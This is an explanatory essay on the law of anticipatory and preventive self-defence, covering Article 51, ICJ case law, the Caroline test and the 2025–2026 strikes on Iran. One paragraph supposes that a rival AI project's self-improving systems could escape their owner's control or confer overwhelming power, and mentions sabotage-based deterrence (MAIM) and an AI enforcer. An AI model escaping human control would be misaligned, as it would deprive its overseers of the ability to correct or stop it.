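# Anticipatory self-defence and preventive strikes against emerging threats

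## The rules on force and the kinds of first strike

Anticipatory self-defence is a state's use of force against an attack that is about to happen. Preventive force is used earlier, against a danger that is still taking shape, such as a weapons programme years from completion. A government may consider either when a hostile rival is building something that could one day destroy its country. Striking now means killing people who have attacked nobody, on a forecast that may be wrong, but a government that waits until the forecast is beyond doubt may have no defence left. States and lawyers disagree about when international law permits such strikes, and the debate has become more urgent since Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026.

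### The ban and its exception

Two articles of the United Nations Charter set the basic rules. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. "Force" here means military force and cyber operations with comparable effects, but not economic pressure. As an exception, Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has done what is necessary to restore peace. Apart from self-defence, force is lawful only if the Council authorises it.

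Most of the dispute over first strikes is about how to read two phrases in Article 51 of the UN Charter, "if an armed attack occurs" and "inherent". Read literally, the first requires a state to wait until it is attacked. But the word "inherent" suggests an older right that the Charter left in place and that may have allowed a state to act sooner. In *Article 51*, a chapter of a standard commentary on the Charter, Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012) side with the prevailing opinion that the Charter article replaced any wider right, though they accept that the later practice of states can shape how lawyers read it.

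The law on force comes from custom as well as the UN Charter. Custom consists of the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained how the two relate in its 1986 ruling in Nicaragua v. United States. Nicaragua had sued over US support for the contras, rebels fighting its government. A US reservation barred the Court from applying multilateral treaties, including the Charter. The Court rejected Washington's argument that this left nothing to judge because the Charter had absorbed the customary rules on force. In the Court's view, Article 51 makes sense only if a customary right of self-defence already existed, and the article leaves much of that right's content to custom. The Charter does not define an armed attack. Necessity (no peaceful or lesser means would avert the attack) and proportionality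 (defensive force must not exceed what averting the attack takes) limit every act of self-defence, though the Charter mentions neither. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the ban on force and the right of self-defence bind all states because they are also custom.

A customary rule rests on what states do, but the Court held that it survives repeated violations as long as states generally treat them as breaches. A state that uses force and then pleads an exception within the rule confirms the rule, even when the plea is a bad one. A government that bombs a reactor and calls it self-defence therefore does not create a right to bomb reactors. Nolte and Randelzhofer hold that a new reading of Article 51 needs general acceptance or established practice, and that a few incidents are not enough, even if other states are slow to object.

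### Who judges a claim of self-defence

A government first decides for itself whether it may strike, and others judge that decision afterwards, rarely in court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 1986 it expressed no view on whether a state may respond to an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the point, and it left the question open again in 2005, in a case between Congo and Uganda. The Security Council could rule, but any of its five permanent members can veto a finding against itself or a friendly state. Where no court has jurisdiction, Nolte and Randelzhofer propose that the striking state present credible evidence to the Council and the General Assembly.

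Lawyers also treat other governments' reactions, and the reasons they give, as evidence of what the law is. PBS reported that in the first days of the 2026 war Oman, which had been mediating nuclear talks between Washington and Tehran, called the US action a violation of international law. Oman and other Gulf states also asserted their own right of self-defence against Iran's attacks. *Israel and US attacks against Iran (2025)* compiles the legal positions that states and international organisations took on the strikes of June 2025. Such evidence is hard to interpret because governments excuse allies and condemn rivals, and silence can mean agreement, fear or indifference. Nolte and Randelzhofer attribute much of the disagreement about Article 51 to disagreement about how to weigh material of this kind.

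### Force that falls short of an armed attack

Article 2(4) bans all force between states, but Article 51 permits self-defence only against an armed attack, which is a narrower category. According to Nolte and Randelzhofer, an armed attack requires force on a relatively large scale, of sufficient gravity and with a substantial effect. An invasion qualifies, but a border patrol crossing a frontier usually does not. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice accepted that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack if the operation's scale and effects would make it one had regular troops carried it out. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may still breach the ban on force. The type of weapon makes no difference, so a cyber operation can also qualify. Nolte and Randelzhofer cite the disabling of vital infrastructure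 that the victim cannot quickly repair, but they add that the victim would have to identify the attacker in time and show that the attack was still going on.

A state that suffers a lesser use of force therefore may not answer with force across the border. It can use force on its own soil, apply non-violent pressure and appeal to the Security Council. Nolte and Randelzhofer admit that this looks counter-intuitive and can leave a state without full protection. They defend the rule by arguing that small exchanges of fire grow into wars and that proportionality is too vague a standard to stop them. Bruno Simma, as a judge of the Court, argued for allowing limited forcible defence below the threshold, but most states have not followed him. The gap makes an early strike harder to justify, because if a skirmish that has already killed soldiers may not be enough, a half-built laboratory looks like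 a much weaker ground. The threshold of Article 51 depends on force already in use, so it is not met by arguing that a country would survive a skirmish but might not survive a nuclear attack.

The right of self-defence also ends once the threat has passed. On 26 June 1993 US warships fired 23 cruise missiles at Iraqi intelligence headquarters in Baghdad, after a failed Iraqi plot to kill former president Bush in Kuwait that April. President Clinton called the strike self-defence. Nolte and Randelzhofer reject that claim because, even if the plot was an armed attack, it was over and no threat of that attack remained. Force used to punish a past wrong is a reprisal, and the law no longer allows armed reprisals.

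### Defending others, and the duty to report

Collective self-defence lets a state use force to help another state that has been attacked, even if the two have no alliance treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the victim must declare that it has suffered an armed attack and must request help. A third state may not act on its own assessment of the situation, because that would make it too easy to present aggression as protection. The helper's legal case therefore depends on the victim's. In 2026 the United States said it was fighting Iran partly in the collective self-defence of Israel, and at Israel's request. That part of its case could be no stronger than Israel's own.

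Article 51 also obliges a state to report its defensive measures to the Security Council immediately, in what diplomats call an Article 51 letter. The Court found no such duty in custom, so failing to send a letter does not by itself make defensive force unlawful under custom, but it can count as evidence that the state did not believe it was defending itself. Nolte and Randelzhofer observe that states have reported more often since that judgment. A letter does not make a strike lawful, but it is useful because it commits a government to a legal theory that others can then challenge, as happened with the US letter of 10 March 2026.

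### Going to war and fighting one

*Jus ad bellum* governs whether a state may resort to force, while *jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties must fight once they are at war. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *jus ad bellum and jus in bello* that the two must stay separate because each side in a war would claim to be the victim. If the protection of prisoners, the wounded and civilians depended on settling who was right, the rules could not be applied. A state acting in lawful self-defence can therefore still commit war crimes, and an aggressor's soldiers have the same protections as any others.

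Striking a target can be lawful under one of the two bodies of law and unlawful under the other. An article in Lawfare on Israel's strikes of June 2025 gives the example of a tank parked far behind the front. The tank threatens nobody at that moment, but in wartime the enemy may destroy it because its loss brings a definite military advantage. A state at peace could strike it only in response to an actual or imminent attack. A government that wants to destroy a distant threat therefore gains a great deal if it can show that a war is already under way, because it no longer has to prove that an attack is imminent.

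In 2026 the United States argued that a state in an ongoing conflict need not show afresh that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate. In *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which the Jewish Virtual Library reprints, the State Department's legal adviser described the operation that began on 28 February as the latest round of a conflict that had been running since at least June 2025, and that the ceasefire and talks had only paused. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a former drafter of letters to the UN Security Council, had already objected that this argument confuses the law on when states may use force with the law on how they must fight. Russia has been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but that did not make its attack on Ukraine lawful. The claim of an ongoing conflict also contradicts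 the US defence secretary's announcement in June 2025 that a ceasefire had ended "the 12-day war".

Scholars disagree about whether the law on resorting to force still applies once an armed conflict is under way. Olivia Flasch, in *Revisiting Application of Jus ad Bellum during an Ongoing International Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2026), defends the traditional view that it applies when a conflict begins and then stops applying until the conflict truly ends. Otherwise, she argues, commanders would have to decide for each strike a question of national self-defence that belongs to governments, and Ukraine could in theory become the aggressor by resuming fire after a lull. Her opponents object that a minor skirmish is enough to start an armed conflict in the legal sense, while only a stable, general close of military operations ends it. A clash too minor to be an armed attack could therefore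 allow either side to bomb the other for years without a new justification.

Flasch concedes the loophole but thinks the danger remote, because law is only one of the things states weigh before fighting. That is hard to accept after the 2026 war, in which the United States resumed bombing after eight months of ceasefire and gave the continuing conflict as its main legal ground. Christopher Greenwood's intermediate position, which Flasch sets out and rejects, seems better. Greenwood holds that the limits of self-defence continue to apply during a war but restrict only a significant widening of it, and that they would hardly matter in a war on the scale of 1939–45. If the same approach were applied to a long ceasefire, commanders would not have to test every strike against those limits, but a government would still have to justify reopening the war.

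### From the launch pad to the laboratory

A state that has sworn to destroy its neighbour could be at any of three stages of preparation. In the first, its crews are fuelling missiles aimed at the neighbour's capital and could launch within hours. In the second, the missiles are ready but the warheads will take a few more months to assemble, after which the army will scatter the finished weapons among bunkers that no bomb can reach. In the third, the state is laying the foundations of a laboratory that might produce a weapon in ten years, if the government at that time still wants one.

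A neighbour deciding whether to strike the missiles has to know what its enemy is doing, while one deciding whether to strike the laboratory has to know what the enemy will be able to do, and will choose to do, a decade from now, perhaps under other leaders. Diplomacy has only hours to work in the case of the missiles, but years in the case of the laboratory. Yet the laboratory is by far the easiest target, so the strike most likely to succeed is the one with the weakest evidence behind it. Much of the debate about preventive force is about how to weigh the chance of success against the strength of the evidence.

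Force against the fuelled missiles is anticipatory self-defence, while force against the laboratory is preventive. How to classify force against the warheads depends on whether "imminent" means only close in time or also takes in other factors, such as whether a later chance to defend will come. Other writers use these terms more loosely. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of the Use of Force in International Law*, notes that some apply "anticipatory" to all self-defence before an attack and others only to its narrowest form. The meaning of "pre-emptive" varies most, and a government's choice of label is little evidence of how near an attack was. The Australian Army Research Centre ties the word to an attack that a state perceives as imminent, but the US government used it much more broadly in 2002. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military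 Strikes on Iran* (2026) records that Israel's defence ministry used it for the strikes of 28 February 2026.

Opinion on when a state may strike falls into five main views:

1. A state may use force only once an armed attack has begun, so even the neighbour of the missile crews must rely on other means until then.
2. A state may also strike first when an attack is imminent and nothing else would stop it, a standard that goes back to the nineteenth-century *Caroline* affair and that covers the fuelled missiles.
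3. A state may strike when waiting would forfeit its last effective chance to defend itself, even if the attack is months away, which can bring in the warheads.
4. A state may destroy a grave enough capability in hostile hands while it is still growing, the laboratory included.
5. Force against a distant danger can be justified, but only a collective body such as the Security Council may decide on it.

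Artificial intelligence could raise the same problem in a less familiar form. A rival AI project is another actor's effort to build AI powerful enough to dominate or endanger others, possibly superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a project might become dangerous without any government deciding on war. If its systems began to develop their own successors with little human help, their abilities could grow faster than outsiders could follow, and the result might give its owner overwhelming power or escape the owner's control. There may be no moment that corresponds to fuelling a missile. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them. A more remote possibility is an AI enforcer, an AI system with a worldwide mandate to uphold agreed limits, including limits on other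 AI projects. But a state that bombs a data centre on another state's territory without that state's consent, or wrecks it by cyber means with comparable effects, is using force within the meaning of Article 2(4) and needs a justification, just as it would for bombing the laboratory.

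## Force only after an armed attack

On the strictest of the five views, a state may not use force in self-defence until an armed attack on it has begun. A government that sees a hostile neighbour fuelling its missiles may put its forces on alert, move its people into shelters and go to the Security Council, but it may not bomb the launch pads. Most academic commentators now reject this conclusion. Nolte and Randelzhofer, who read Article 51 narrowly in most respects, report that the prevailing opinion among their colleagues is that states have a very narrow right to act before an imminent attack, and they come to accept this view themselves. The strict view has far more support among governments than among academics.

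### The words of Article 51

The textual argument rests on a contrast between the phrase "if an armed attack occurs" and Article 2(4), which bans the "threat or use of force". The drafters therefore had threats in mind, yet they left them out of the self-defence exception and assigned them instead to the Security Council, which may act on a "threat to the peace". On this reading, a threatened state takes its case to the Council, and only a state under attack may use force without the Council's approval.

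Article 51 is an exception to a general ban on force, and whatever falls outside the exception stays banned. The usual answer, that "if" does not mean "only if", would be fair about an isolated sentence but does not establish a wider right here. Defenders of that right need another source for it, and the candidate is the older right that the word "inherent" (*droit naturel* in the French text) may have preserved. Perhaps the drafters mentioned armed attack only as the most obvious occasion for using that older right.

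The history somewhat supports this reading. *Self-defence as a justification for war* recounts that the Charter contains Article 51 because middle-sized states at the 1945 San Francisco conference would not give up their inherent right to defend themselves. But their insistence shows only that they wanted to keep a right of self-defence, not how early they thought it allowed them to strike.

The content of the older right is also unclear. Until the early twentieth century the law let states go to war freely, so a government that called its war defensive was usually making a political point. Self-defence mattered legally only when states used force without being at war, and even then, Nolte and Randelzhofer observe, its limits were unclear and it overlapped with self-help. Later writers have relied on the supposed customary right to justify using force to rescue nationals abroad and even to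 protect economic interests in foreign countries. If all of that survived 1945, the ban in Article 2(4) would prohibit little. The prevailing explanation of "inherent" is narrower. It holds that states outside the United Nations also have the right, and that members may help a non-member that is attacked.

The Nicaragua judgment also poses a difficulty for the argument that custom preserves a wide right of self-defence. Any older right would have survived in customary law, yet the International Court of Justice (1986), ruling on that law, still made self-defence "subject to the State concerned having been the victim of an armed attack". The word "inherent" therefore cannot establish a wider right by itself. If states may lawfully use force against an imminent attack, it is because governments have come to accept that reading of the law, and the evidence for it has to come from what they have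 said and done.

### War on a state's own judgment

The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 had already outlawed war except in self-defence, but each government still decided for itself what self-defence covered. In 1945 the drafters of the Charter tied the exception to an armed attack, which other governments can usually observe, as when troops cross a border or bombs fall on a city. A claim that an attack is imminent is a forecast by one of the two parties, often based on intelligence it will not publish. Nolte and Randelzhofer set out the argument that no objective criteria settle whether an attack is imminent, so the state that wants to strike makes the decision, and the risk of abuse would make the rule ineffective. Governments now plead self-defence for almost every unilateral use of force, so a loose exception would leave very little prohibited.

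Governments can abuse a right to strike first by lying about a threat, or be honestly wrong about one. Requiring an actual attack has the advantage of guarding against both, without anyone having to determine whether a government is lying or mistaken.

Evidence about hostile plans can be very poor. In Congo v. Uganda, Uganda told the International Court of Justice (2005) that Congo and Sudan had conspired against it in 1998. It offered an undated, unsigned report by its own military intelligence, unsigned and sometimes illegible witness statements, and a speech by its president. The Court found that it could not safely rely on any of this, although Uganda's lawyers had had years to document the alleged events. A government that must decide within days whether its neighbour is about to attack will seldom have better evidence. Nolte and Randelzhofer think that the invasion of Iraq in 2003 bore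 out the fear of abuse, and they would place a heavy burden of proof on any state that strikes first. That would discourage some bad claims, but the state would not have to meet the burden until after it had struck.

A right to strike first would also arguably favour powerful states, since few countries have the satellites to detect an attack in preparation and the aircraft to stop it. The International Court of Justice raised a similar objection in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it refused to let a state intervene on another's territory to collect evidence, partly because such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States". The Court repeated the passage in 1986.

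### What the Court decided, and what it left open

Naderi (2026), in *Weapons of Legal Justification*, gives a full defence of the strict view and treats three judgments of the International Court of Justice as having settled the matter. The judgments support the strict view less than Naderi claims. Naderi also says the Court limited self-defence to "a genuine, present armed aggression", but takes the phrase from Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, an open letter by international lawyers, not from a judgment.

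In Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice declined to give any view on imminent attacks. Naderi relies heavily on the Court's sentence about being "the victim of an armed attack", but that sentence comes one paragraph later, and the Court can hardly have used it to decide an issue it had just set aside.

The second case arose from the Iran-Iraq War, in which both sides endangered ships in the Persian Gulf. According to the extract in the International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* (2003), a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the US flag, on 16 October 1987. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian offshore oil installations three days later. It attacked more installations on 18 April 1988. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado (2018), in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, count three complexes in all, which Iran's national oil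 company ran for commercial purposes.

The International Court of Justice (2003) records that the United States notified the Security Council that it was responding to what it regarded as armed attacks by Iran. This contradicts Naderi, who writes that Washington admitted that no attack had taken place. The dispute was therefore about proof. The Court required the United States to prove that it had suffered an armed attack for which Iran was responsible, and found that it had not done so. It added that whether force was necessary is "not purely a question for the subjective judgment of the party". Iran still lost its claim, because the Court found no breach of the commercial treaty under which it had sued. The ruling supports the strict view's premise that a state may not be the final judge of its own case, but it does not decide when self-defence begins, since a court could demand equally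 strict proof that an attack was imminent.

Congo v. Uganda comes closest to a ruling on preventive force. Ugandan troops pushed deep into Congo in August 1998 and later took towns and airports hundreds of kilometres from their own border. A document from Uganda's High Command listed five aims for the operation. Only one concerned past events, namely the support that Congo and Sudan had given Ugandan rebels. The others included denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory and preventing attacks by "genocidal elements". The International Court of Justice described these security needs as "essentially preventative". It held that Article 51 allows force only within strict confines, and does not let a state use it "to protect perceived security interests beyond these parameters". The Court said that a concerned state has other means available, in particular recourse to the Security Council.

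That passage is hard to reconcile with bombing a laboratory for what it may produce in ten years. It leaves more room for bombing missiles that are about to be launched, because the Court did not say exactly where the "parameters" lie and again declined to rule on imminent attacks. Uganda's generals had written about prevention, but its lawyers, who evidently did not expect that argument to succeed, insisted that Uganda had been responding to past attacks and not to an anticipated one. The Court therefore did not need to decide the question.

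### The governments that hold this view

The main support for the strict reading comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. At their January 2024 summit in Kampala, the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement (2024) declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted", citing United Nations practice and the rulings of the Court. They also condemned "the doctrine of pre-emptive attack". In October 2025, their foreign ministers repeated the condemnation in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Kampala Declaration* (2025) and denounced Israel's attacks on Iran since 13 June of that year as unprovoked.

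Members of the Movement seem to reject even a narrow right to act first against an imminent attack. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Self-defense* notes that a 2004 UN panel, the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, opposed rewriting Article 51 but accepted that a state might have to act first against a real and imminent danger. Nolte and Randelzhofer record that members of the Movement criticised the panel for accepting this, and appealed to the Court's case law. Opposition to rewriting Article 51 is weaker evidence, because the panel opposed it too. The sentence condemning "pre-emptive attack" also objects to sorting countries into good and evil, so it appears to be aimed at the US policy of 2002, which went far beyond imminent attacks.

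Reactions to particular strikes are weaker evidence. When the Security Council met on 28 February 2026, Pakistan condemned "unwarranted attacks" on Iran, Dawn reported. Iran's delegate said the operation met "none of the criteria of lawful self-defense", according to the United Nations' *10112th Meeting (PM)*. A government could make either statement and still accept a right to use force against imminent attacks, if it thought that none was imminent here. The Institute of International Law (2026), a body of senior jurists, took that position a month later. It criticised the operation because international law gives no basis for preventive self-defence without "an actual or manifestly imminent armed attack", and it said that all lesser threats should be left to the Security Council.

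Naderi attributes the growing divide between scholars and the Non-Aligned governments to a "snowball effect", in which academics and military-manual writers, mostly from a few Western states, cite one another until their citations look like a new customary rule. This explanation probably gives too little weight to the substantive arguments that persuaded scholars such as Nolte and Randelzhofer. It is still a good point about legal method, because customary law is made by states rather than academics. It is difficult to claim general acceptance for a new reading of Article 51 when such a large group of governments keeps rejecting it.

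### Attacks already under way

Under the strict view, an attack "occurs" once the missile has left its launcher, so the target state need not wait for the explosion. It may shoot the missile down and may also strike the launcher before it fires again. Lawyers call this interception. A state hardly needs Article 51 to destroy a missile over its own territory, because it may use force on its own soil.

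Slower attacks are harder to classify. The Japanese carriers that raided Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 had been at sea since late November. If the US Navy had found and sunk them on 6 December, it would seem perverse to call the United States the aggressor. Yet Tokyo could still have recalled the fleet, unlike a ballistic missile in flight. If an attack begins once the attacker is committed to it, even before its weapons are on their way, then crews fuelling missiles on a final order may also have begun one. The strict view would then differ little from its nearest rival. To keep the two distinct, supporters of the strict view have to require some outward act by the attacking forces, such as a launch or a departure for the target. Nolte and Randelzhofer instead take such cases to support a narrow right to act first, reasoning that some attacks can only be stopped before they do irreversible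 damage.

A country that has been bombed on three successive nights may use force before a fourth raid, because the right of self-defence lasts as long as the attack does. According to Nolte and Randelzhofer, the defender may pursue the enemy across the border and use considerably more force than the enemy did, until the specific impulse behind the attack has gone. A remaining "latent general threat" does not justify continuing to use force.

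Small raids, weeks apart, are harder to classify. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States relied on a series of incidents, and the International Court of Justice held that even together they were not an armed attack on the United States. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the raids included one in June 1998 in which rebels killed 33 students at a technical school in Uganda and abducted 106. The Court said that even if such raids could be added together, there was no proof that Congo was behind them. It has thus never ruled out adding raids together. That helps protect a state under repeated attack, but it also helps a government that wants to justify a preventive war, since a hostile neighbour has usually done something violent in the past. Uganda tried this and failed, mainly because it could not link the rebels to the Congolese government. The Court also remarked that seizing distant airports would not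 have seemed necessary or proportionate in any case.

### The first blow

The main objection to the strict view is that a state cannot be expected to wait for a first strike with modern weapons before using force. Governments signed the Charter in June 1945, six weeks before Hiroshima, when a country could expect to survive the opening attack of a war and then defend itself. According to Naderi, Israel's ambassador told the Security Council on 13 June 2025 that a state need not wait for a nuclear weapon to go off before responding.

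Defenders of the strict view reply that the Charter leaves a threatened state other ways to protect itself. It can reduce the harm of an attack by dispersing its forces, sheltering its people and protecting the weapons with which it would retaliate. It can intercept what the enemy launches, and it can call on the Security Council, although a veto may leave the Council unable to act. This is a good reply for conventional attacks, because a state with enough warning to strike first normally has enough warning to prepare its defences. It is much weaker for a small country facing nuclear missiles, because a single missile that gets through could destroy a city. Nolte and Randelzhofer concede that nuclear powers can accept tight limits on striking first only while they could still defend themselves after a surprise attack. If they lost that ability, the law would stay the same, but they would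 be less likely to obey it.

Most members of the Non-Aligned Movement have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and would be among the countries least able to absorb a first attack. Yet they defend the rule that might require them to absorb one. Their position makes sense if they expect to suffer mistaken or dishonest first strikes more often than they would need to launch a justified one.

A strict reader can also admit that a first strike might, on rare occasions, save a country, and still refuse to make a legal exception for it, because every government that wants a war will claim to qualify. A state that really faced such a threat would strike, break the law, and hope that other governments treated it leniently. This reasoning is convincing in the case of the laboratory, where there are years to prepare defences, negotiate and go to the Council, but much less so in the case of the missiles.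 Evidence of a coming attack will rarely be better than when the crews are fuelling on a final order, and the Council cannot do anything useful in the hours that remain. A law that forbids the strike even then would require a government to let its people die for the sake of a clear rule.

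## Force against an imminent attack and the Caroline test

Most academic lawyers would allow a strike on the fuelled missiles. The standard they apply comes from letters that American and British officials exchanged in the 1840s about a steamboat, the *Caroline*.

### The raid at Schlosser

In December 1837 militia loyal to Britain put down a short rebellion in Upper Canada, now southern Ontario. The rebel leaders fled to New York State, gathered American recruits and on 16 December occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River. The island was Canadian, and Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod* points out that Britain's claim of self-defence would otherwise have been much weaker. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy who later negotiated over the affair, wrote that by 29 December several hundred men on the island had twelve cannon and were firing on the Canadian shore. His letters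 and those of Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, appear in *The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster* (1848). The *Caroline*, a privately owned American steamer, was ferrying men and weapons to the rebels.

That night a party of British volunteers set out in boats to capture the Caroline. They expected to find it at Navy Island, but it was docked at Schlosser, on the American side. They boarded it anyway and, as The Canadian Encyclopedia recounts, killed a watchman. They then set the ship on fire and let it drift towards Niagara Falls.

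The raid nearly caused a war three years later. Alexander McLeod, a Canadian, had boasted of taking part and of killing an American, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Alexander McLeod, 1841*. When he visited New York in November 1840, state authorities arrested him for murder and arson. Britain demanded his release, arguing that the raid was an official act for which no individual should be held responsible. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, warned that no politician in London could prevent war if New York executed McLeod, according to the introduction to Webster's papers. A jury acquitted him.

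### What the two governments agreed

Webster set out the American position on 24 April 1841 in a letter to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington. He wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight or told the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough. Webster did not believe Britain could show all this.

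Ashburton replied on 28 July 1842, accepting Webster's principles and arguing that the facts met them. He asked how long a man must wait for the authorities when an assailant on forbidden ground has a weapon long enough to reach him. American militia on a neighbouring island had watched the rebels fire and done nothing, so the British commander had no reason to expect help. The raiders had gone at night so that fewer people would be killed, and had burned the ship because the current was too strong for them to take her away. In an 1841 letter that the U.S. Senate later printed, Palmerston had also argued that destroying her would keep more recruits and supplies from reaching the island and make it harder for the rebels to cross to the Canadian mainland.

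Ashburton conceded that the raid had violated American territory, and regretted that Britain had not explained and apologised at once. On 6 August Webster answered that the president would drop the complaint, although the two governments had not agreed on whether Britain had kept to the rule they both accepted.

Modern lawyers find three requirements in Webster's letter. They derive imminence from "instant" and "no moment for deliberation", and necessity from "overwhelming" and "no choice of means". Proportionality comes from a later sentence, where Webster wrote that the act must be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it".

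### How near the attack must be

Evidence that an attack is imminent can concern the enemy's capability, its decision to attack or its preparations. Capability alone proves little, since any neighbour with an air force could attack tomorrow. Proof of a decision would be the most valuable evidence but is the hardest to get. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, observes that a small circle usually takes such decisions, beyond the reach of foreign intelligence services and, later, historians.

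Preparations are easier to see than intentions. An army about to attack calls up reserves, moves fuel and ammunition forward and puts its forces on alert. An army that fears an attack does much the same, and so does a government that is bluffing, so preparations have to be judged alongside whatever is known of intentions. Kurtulus would rely on material conditions instead of guessing at motives. On this account, a first strike is pre-emptive, meaning that it answers an imminent attack, only if there is an acute crisis with both sides' forces on high alert, each side has offensive weapons that the other could destroy, and their offensive strength is roughly equal. These conditions come from Cold War thinking about nuclear war between two superpowers. Rough equality seems a poor legal requirement, because a much weaker state can still be about to attack.

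### What "no choice of means" requires

Read literally, "no choice of means" would forbid force while diplomacy was still possible. In *Docking the Caroline*, Green distinguishes two versions of the idea that force must be a last resort. Under the stricter version, a state must try peaceful means and fail before it uses force. Under the other, it need not try them if they could not reasonably be expected to work. Green concludes from state practice since 1945 that the law follows the more lenient version. Governments often mention failed talks when they defend a use of force, but they do not treat talks as a legal precondition, and other states do not always condemn those that skipped them. In 2001 the United States made demands of the Taliban before attacking Afghanistan, but did not suggest that the law required it to. Webster's letter already allowed for force without a prior warning,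 since Britain could have satisfied him on this point by showing that a warning would have been useless.

The test for diplomacy is therefore whether talks, a warning or an appeal to the Security Council would probably avert the attack in time. The more time there is, the harder it is to show that they would not. The requirement that the need for self-defence be "overwhelming" is also stricter than current law. Green cites Britain's war to recover the Falkland Islands in 1982, which other states generally accepted as self-defence although Argentina's invasion did not threaten Britain's survival.

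"No moment for deliberation" cannot be taken literally, or a state would lose its right to act by planning its response. British forces took 23 days to respond in the Falklands, and the coalition that freed Kuwait in 1991 waited five months. In both cases, the attack had already happened and the occupation was continuing. Green concludes that the need to respond must be immediate, but that the state may take a reasonable time to respond, including time spent negotiating.

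### Proportionate to what?

Defensive force might have to match the scale of the attack, or it might have to be no greater than what is needed to stop the attack. These two standards can lead to very different results. In Kashmir in 1947 and 1948, India sent regular troops against a fairly small number of tribesmen. The response was out of scale with the attack, but a force of equal size would have struggled to stop scattered raids. Green reports that the members of the Security Council implicitly accepted India's response.

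Governments mostly judge whether force is proportionate by what is needed to stop the attack. Russia called Israel's 2006 operation against Hezbollah in Lebanon disproportionate and Israel defended it, but both judged it by what its defensive purpose required. Other governments have compared the scale of force used by each side, as Argentina did when it criticised Israel's incursions into Lebanon in 1972. Green thinks the defensive purpose comes first but scale remains a check on it, so overthrowing a government in response to a limited attack would almost certainly go too far.

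A state that strikes first can compare its force only with the attack it expects, so an exaggerated forecast would justify a larger strike. Measuring force by what will stop the attack reduces this risk, because it ties the strike to particular weapons and units.

### The three requirements applied to the missiles

Suppose satellites show crews fuelling ten missiles 300 kilometres beyond the border, and an intercepted order sets the launch for six hours later. The threatened state has evidence that its adversary can attack, is preparing to attack and has decided to do so. The case for imminence would be weak if there were no intercepted order and the same army fuelled its missiles every spring for an exercise.

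The government telephones the enemy's capital and gets no answer. It appeals to the Security Council, which cannot act before dawn. The government's interceptors could probably shoot down seven of the ten missiles, leaving three to hit a city. Force therefore looks necessary, but it would not be if the interceptors could reliably stop all ten or if jamming the launch signal would work.

Suppose that the three missiles would kill about 200 people and that destroying the launchers would kill 300 soldiers. If force had to match the expected attack, the strike would be doubtful. If force must only be no greater than is needed to stop the attack, the strike is proportionate, provided that no smaller strike would stop it. Bombing the factory that makes the missiles would not be proportionate, because it would not prevent the launch at dawn.

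### Norway at Nuremberg

Germany invaded Norway and Denmark on 9 April 1940. At the Nuremberg trial, German leaders argued that they had been forced to act before the Allies occupied Norway. In its judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, the tribunal quoted Webster's formula as the test that any "preventive action in foreign territory" must meet, and found that Germany had not met it.

The German claim had some factual basis, because the Allies had planned operations in Norwegian waters. The tribunal held that these plans had not caused the invasion. Germany had been considering invading Norway since October 1939 and wanted bases there from which to attack England and France. The prosecution recalled, in a passage also on PHDN, that in that same month Hitler publicly denied having any conflict with the northern states. German officials also disagreed about whether the Allies were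 coming, with the naval attaché in Oslo believing they were and the legation he served in believing they were not.

The defence also argued that Germany alone could judge whether it had needed to act. It relied on reservations that many governments had made when they signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. *Remembering the Caroline* notes that prosecutors had built much of the charge of aggressive war on that pact. In a passage that PHDN also reproduces, the tribunal answered that others must be able to judge a claim of self-defence.

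The Nuremberg judgment gave the *Caroline* formula much of its modern authority, but it is limited evidence of a right to strike first today. The tribunal was judging Germany's 1940 invasion of Norway, which predated the UN Charter, and it used the formula only to reject Germany's claim of self-defence. Norway was also neutral, as the United States had been in 1837, so in both cases force was used against a country that was not itself the attacker.

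### Israel's first strike in 1967

On 5 June 1967 Israeli aircraft attacked air bases in Egypt, Syria and Jordan and destroyed about 80 per cent of those countries' warplanes on the ground. Within days Israeli troops had taken the Sinai peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. Kurtulus documents that textbooks of international law and military history have treated the strike as a classic example of force against an imminent attack.

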